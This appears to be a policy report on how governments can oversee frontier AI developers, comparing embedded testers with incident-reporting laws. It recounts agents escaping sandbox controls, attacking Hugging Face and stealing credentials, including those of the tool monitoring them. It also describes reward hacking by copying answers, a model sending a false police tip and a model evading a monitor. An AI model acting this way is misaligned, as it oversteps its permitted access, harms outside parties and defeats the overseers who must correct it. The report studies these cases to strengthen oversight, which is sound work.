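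They compare this with the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court found that the White House had probably violated the Constitution by coercing the companies. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

Their remedy is an evaluator that would test both commercial and government models and report to Congress. FAI's version of the commentary suggests placing it in the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. A later version suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until it lost its funding in 1995.

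The commentary's diagnosis is persuasive, but its remedy has gaps. The party that controls Congress often controls the White House too, and may be no more willing to embarrass the president. The commentary also recommends that independent researchers start immediately with the models anyone can buy, but that would reveal little about versions built only for classified work, such as Claude Gov, where a hidden loyalty could do the most harm. An evaluator of those versions would need staff with security clearances and, judging by the auditing experiment, access to weights and training data.

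### Protections against political direction

CAISI's status currently depends on the Commerce Secretary, who re-established it under a new name in 2025. In a hearing recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, a member of Congress said that a forthcoming bill, the Great American AI Act, would formalise the centre. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but to make it independent, the law would also have to protect its director from dismissal and let it publish without permission. Even that protection for the director might not hold, because the Supreme Court has since 2020 allowed presidents to remove several officials whom Congress had tried to protect. The head of the Government Accountability Office is safer, with a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short.

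UK AISI is formally no more independent, since it is part of a government department. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which took over the official economic forecasts from the Treasury in 2010, is a good example for Britain to follow. The Chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Parliament could give the institute's head the same protection fairly easily, although ministers would still control the institute's budget.

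Publication works best on a fixed timetable. If a testing body had to issue a short report on every major model within, say, 60 days of release, a missing report would be easy to notice. The reports should use the same format for domestic and foreign models and put dangerous details in a classified annex. The government already asks something similar of companies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists sharing information publicly among ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without authorisation.

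Agencies should also record every change to a model that anyone in government requests, including requests by telephone. Each entry should give the official's name, the legal basis, the exact wording of the request, what the company did, and whether the change affected the public's version. If the company keeps an identical copy, neither side can edit the record unnoticed. Legislators could see entries at once and the public after a year or two, with exceptions for secrets such as the NNSA's warning signs. As of December 2026, no government has announced such a record. It would take little work to keep, and honest officials could use it to prove what they had asked for.

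A record cannot capture what a company does to please the government without being asked, but testers can look for the results by asking a model matching questions about each party. Suppose the model refuses 3% of 1,000 requests to criticise one party's leader and 6% of 1,000 requests to criticise the other's. The standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, so a three-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. This method can detect a general slant but would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the questions.

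Legislators have so far mostly written letters. Besides Budd and Khanna, senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about access to AI models. The letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) is addressed to six senior officials, which suggests that it is hard to tell who is responsible. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, but as a member of the minority party he could not compel them. A better arrangement would require the testing body to send its full findings to the White House and to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee at the same time.

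Testing by a second country has the best record of these protections. CAISI published no reports devoted to American models, but UK AISI publicly reported GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets and Mythos 5.2's ability to evade a monitor. An American president cannot dismiss UK AISI's staff. More governments could help. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes a network of ten government bodies, including Kenya's and the European Union's, that works on shared testing methods.

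However, foreign testers depend on the same companies for access, and Washington could press those companies to withdraw it. Britain also wants American investment, so its ministers may not always welcome a harsh report. The United States is unlikely to show even a close ally the models it uses for its most secret work. For joint tests of other models, each country should keep the right to publish its own results even if its partner objects.

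## Judging whether inside work catches harm sooner than regulation

Whether a government team catches harm sooner than a regulator would depends on two delays. The discovery delay is the time from a model's first harmful behavior until someone who can act on the problem sees it. The repair delay is the time from then until a repair works. Protection from political interference helps keep the team honest, but it doesn't show that the team catches harm sooner.

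Government staff with good access can shorten the discovery delay by themselves, by looking where nobody else is looking. They have much less influence over the repair delay, because the company makes the repair.

### What the reporting laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and says large developers must also send the office regular assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The public will learn little from any of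 this before 2027, when the office must start publishing anonymised annual summaries, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law allows 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

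The EU AI Act is vaguer. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, start in December 2027.

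All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't directly reduce the time it takes to notice one. A developer that takes six months to notice a problem and two weeks to report it has met California's deadline.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a coding model learns during post-training to use any password it finds. Call that day 0, and suppose the company launches the model on day 60. In one scenario, government staff receive the model 30 days before launch and discover the behavior ten days later. In the other, nobody outside the company tests the model, a customer suffers serious damage a month after launch, and the company takes five days to trace it to the model. The repair takes ten days in both scenarios. All these figures are assumptions except the legal deadlines.

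| Event | With joint testing | With a reporting law only |
|---|---|---|
| The habit appears | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Somebody able to act finds it | Day 40 | Day 95 |
| The company finishes the repair | Day 50 | Day 105 |
| Deadline for telling the regulator | None | Day 100 under the EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach; day 110 in California, if the incident qualifies |

Joint testing saves 55 days here, all by finding the flaw sooner. Without it, customers use the flawed model for 45 days, and California's officials could hear about the flaw five days after the company has repaired it. The report would still help warn other developers, but it would not have sped up the repair.

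If the testers find only one in three flaws of this kind, the average time saved falls to about 18 days. If the company never launches the model, testers with a pre-release agreement may never receive it, and the reporting law may not cover it. This was roughly the situation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had testing agreements with the American and British governments when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the case is a fair test of whether such agreements give early warning. The dates are also unusually well documented. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles them from a presentation OpenAI gave at a security conference.

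On 8 May, an agent in training discovered it could save files in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Within days, other agents were using the store as a message board. On 26 May they used it to reach the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. On 26 June they exploited a previously unknown flaw to run their own commands on the store, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI deleted the messages and patched the flaw, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages.

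According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), an internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

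Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled because the attackers had used them.

Taking the discovery of the agents' internet access seriously would have helped more than discovering it earlier. The access was discovered within a few days at most, but it was not repaired for at least a month, and the repair of 4 July held for only four days. OpenAI did not understand what the agents had done until 55 days after they first reached the internet.

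Government staff who test models before release could not have caught the message board on OpenAI's network. OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models involved as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Governments could test the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a test on a government computer would not have revealed the message board.

Government staff with continuing access to the internal logs might have seen the message board a week or two before the internal team did. They could have helped more on 27 June, ten days before the most important week of the attack, by disputing the decision to continue. An official with no interest in finishing the evaluation on time may well have judged the alert differently, but could only have argued, because no agreement gives government staff the power to stop an experiment.

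Access to training records might have given an even earlier warning. Sabin reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws when their proper tools failed. In one case an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. A specialist who read a sample of the highly rewarded attempts could have spotted this behavior before the agents tried it on another company.

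On the other hand, software could have done much of the same job. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its production guardrails, which it had switched off for the test, would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company also says the monitoring of written reasoning it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This weakens the argument for government staff, unless their job includes checking that the company leaves the monitoring on.

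### What a reporting duty could have added

SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. A loss of control counts under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*). The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

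The European duty has a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the damage never reached it. OpenAI had begun releasing Sol by then, so a European lawyer could still argue that the duty applied.

If California's 15-day deadline had covered the agents' behaviour, the report's due date would have depended on which event started the 15 days. The sighting in late May would have made the report due by about 15 June, three weeks before the worst of the attack. The alert of 27 June would have made it due on 12 July, probably while the attack was going on. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI understood what had happened, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public.

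A reporting law can therefore give as much warning as an official working inside the company, if it covers near misses and somebody reads the reports promptly. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three would have made much less difference than starting the reporting period in May.

Legal powers also matter after an incident. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was a sensible limit for three people with six days on site, but it excluded both missed warnings, which the public knows about because OpenAI chose to describe them. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed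 the company and does not have to accept its choice of dates.

### The false police tip

In the weeks after the attack, two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

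In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam at the receiving end, so it probably wasted little police time. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

Anthropic also had testing agreements with both governments, but they were of little use here because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025 and pre-release testing had ended long before. METR's team was working on Anthropic's models from August, but it was studying how fast they were improving. A government employee with a similar assignment would also have missed the tip.

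Someone assigned to check what Claude sent to outside websites could have found the tip within days. The work requires access to logs and perhaps a simple program that picks out forms submitted to government addresses. It doesn't require a security clearance or a doctorate, and Anthropic could have done it without help. A reporting law would probably have added nothing, since the tip injured nobody and the company could not report what it hadn't noticed.

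These two cases became famous because they were striking, so they may not be typical. The auditor Anna August (2026) reports in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. If government staff had caught a hundred lesser problems early, few people would have heard about them.

### Evidence from banks and nuclear plants

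There is no controlled comparison of AI companies with and without government staff inside, but banking has something close to one. A US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, and *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), by Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, compares the banks those offices had supervised with similar banks in the same place at the same time. After a closure, the affected banks paid out more cash to shareholders, borrowed more relative to their own capital and became more likely to fail.

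The result is relevant to the worry about capture, which the New York Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs illustrated. If supervisors who work close to banks mainly did them favours, closing the local office should have made the banks safer. On average, the benefit of nearby supervisors' knowledge seems to have outweighed any harm from what they overlooked out of friendliness.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a larger disruption in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff left rather than move, and examinations fell by roughly a third. The lenders had not asked for the move, and the rules they had to follow stayed the same. Compared with lenders elsewhere, they grew faster, made riskier loans, relied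 more on low-quality capital and were more likely to fail.

Both studies suggest that examination by people adds something that written rules do not. However, they measured how much risk the banks took, not how quickly anyone found a problem, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much sooner supervision catches harm. The supervisors also had legal powers, which government testers at AI companies lack. Finally, supervision may discourage deliberate risk-taking by bank managers more than it prevents accidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which nobody at OpenAI wanted.

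Nuclear power is closer to AI in that accidents are the main worry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and nearly every site now has at least two. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the company to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Every American plant has inspectors, so researchers cannot compare plants with and without them. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, and one of the most instructive is a failure.

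In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors worked at the site. They knew about some symptoms, such as air filters that kept clogging with rust and acid deposits, but did not connect them with the vessel.

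The regulator also had the power to act but hesitated. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, because similar plants had developed cracks. They then accepted the company's request to wait until mid-February.

As at OpenAI, people on site had seen the warning signs without understanding them. An agency can reduce this risk by sending specialists from headquarters every few months to review each site's odd or unexplained events. A visitor is more likely to ask why the filters clog every week, because a resident who sees it happen may get used to it.

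### Powers that voluntary work lacks

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined gaps in Britain's arrangements. It called UK AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it. But it warned that such cooperation does not guarantee that companies will provide access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when their own safety assessments differ from the government's.

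The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Four of them concern powers that an inside team would need when a company stops cooperating.

No British law lets the government demand access to a model, so when Anthropic declined to submit one to UK AISI in September, the institute had to accept the decision.

Developers have no general duty to report AI incidents to the British government. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of another Commons committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Mandatory incident reporting was still on the list of gaps in November. UK AISI can publish its own results but has no power to publish evidence that the company holds.

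A developer that misleads the testers or ignores a finding risks bad publicity and perhaps a worse relationship with ministers. The committee also found Britain's rules on liability and redress inadequate.

Nobody in the British government can halt a deployment on safety grounds. Even if a British official had been at OpenAI on 27 June and telephoned a minister, the minister could not have stopped the evaluation. The power to halt a deployment would matter most for models whose weights a company intends to publish.

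Legal powers would have limits. The committee noted that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could ban the sale of an untested model in Britain, but it can't send inspectors into an office in San Francisco. A company might also respond by launching later in Britain or not at all, which would hurt British businesses more than the company.

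Enforcement powers could also damage the cooperation that testers rely on. Engineers who talk to UK AISI every day might bring a lawyer if the institute could fine their employer. One solution would be to leave testing with the institute and give the powers to a separate regulator, which would act on the institute's written findings. Engineers would still know that their answers could reach the regulator, but the people questioning them would not set the penalty.

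### Three proposals that combine both methods

Three proposals from 2026 would give outside scrutiny some legal force. They differ mainly in how often someone inspects the company and what happens when that person finds a danger.

Anthropic (2026) published its framework in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack. The framework would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models, and publish a review. Anthropic suggests a government body could eventually do this job.

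The framework deals sensibly with companies that shop around for a lenient evaluator. An agency could rate the evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in important cases, much as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors. Anthropic's enforcement options include fines, a ban on launching further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

OpenAI made its public statement only 74 days after one of its agents first wrote to Artifactory, so the entire affair could have happened between two six-monthly reports. The framework's definition of an incident also largely follows California's, so it might have excluded the attack for the same reasons.

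One of the suggested limits on the agency would be a bigger problem for government staff. The agency could not act on its own assessment of risk, only on specified violations, such as a missing report, or on a significant danger that the developer or the independent evaluator had found. If government scientists discovered a danger that both had missed, the agency could not use the discovery to block the model unless the scientists were serving as the official evaluator. The limit would usefully stop officials from inventing a risk to punish a company they disliked. A better version would let the agency act on its own staff's findings, but only after a court had reviewed the evidence.

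In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without human involvement), and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators would address the timing problem in the June framework because they would be present between reports. If the law required them, a company also could not end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

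The speed limits are harder to defend. A legal limit needs an agreed measure of speed, and METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely depending on the method. A company accused of moving too fast could choose a credible method that put it within the limit. Competitors will also suspect Amodei, as the head of a leading company, of wanting to preserve its lead. He can reply that Anthropic has already taken some of these steps voluntarily, but it still has a commercial interest in what a law requires of other companies.

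In her essay, August argues for registering frontier models before deployment, reporting incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and independently auditing testing environments as well as released products. She does not want to slow anyone down. Of the three proposals, hers is the most clearly aimed at what went wrong at OpenAI in May and June.

She illustrates the need with a university that hired her to audit a chatbot. The chatbot was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but it had started opening students' personal records. Engineers found this in the access logs and fixed it. They kept no official record because no rule required one and nobody was responsible for tracking such events. The European rules would not have helped, since the chatbot was not a high-risk system and a near miss without harm is not a serious incident.

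The obvious objection to reporting near misses is that there would be too many. If developers filed 20,000 reports a year and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for six people. A government could afford six people, but they would have no time left to investigate anything. Developers would need to group similar events and report only the more serious groups individually.

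A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for problems, especially if reports lead to fines. American aviation partly addresses this with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. AI law could similarly protect a developer that promptly reports a near miss, while punishing one that hides it.

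Registration seems the least useful of August's three requirements for catching harm early, because the prototype that attacked Hugging Face was never going to be deployed. Audits of testing environments could have covered it. But an auditor who visits once a year would probably have missed an episode that lasted ten weeks, so her proposal would work better alongside Amodei's embedded evaluators.

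### What an overseer should measure

An agency with its own staff inside a developer could test the claim about speed directly by recording five things about every serious problem.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Discovery delay | Days from the first harmful behaviour in the logs to the first sighting by somebody who could act |
| Repair delay | Days from that sighting to a repair that passes a retest |
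| Share repaired | Serious findings with a successful retest, divided by all serious findings |
| First finder | Whether government staff, the company, a victim or another outsider saw the problem first |
| Serious incidents missed | Incidents that staff had the access to detect but learned about from somebody else |

Who found each problem first is the easiest fact to record and probably the most informative. If the company's own monitoring nearly always finds problems first, government staff may still help get them repaired, but they are not providing early warning.

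The median repair delay can mislead because it leaves out problems that nobody has repaired. A company that fixed the easy flaws in a day and ignored the hard ones would have a very short median delay. The agency should therefore publish the number of open findings and the age of the oldest alongside the median. It should also restart the clock when a repair fails. Under that rule, OpenAI's patch of 4 July would not have counted as a repair.

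Missed problems are the hardest to count, because nobody on the team has seen them. Two teams that test the same model separately can estimate the number. Suppose CAISI finds 12 serious flaws and UK AISI finds 10, with 6 in common. UK AISI has found half of the flaws that CAISI found. If it also found half of the flaws that CAISI missed, its 10 flaws are half of the total, so there are about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about 4. The true number is likely to be higher, because two teams with similar training tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

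The company can also plant a few harmless flaws without telling the testers and count how many they find. Anthropic's nuclear classifier was accidentally tested in a similar way when it flagged the company's own red-teamers.

Each developer has perhaps a dozen serious problems a year, which is too few to draw firm conclusions from one year's figures. The agency should decide before it starts what result would change its mind. For example, if government staff had not been first to find any of 20 serious problems after two years, the agency could be 95% confident that they find fewer than about one in seven first. It would then do better to spend the money on automated monitoring of the company's logs and on people to read near-miss reports.
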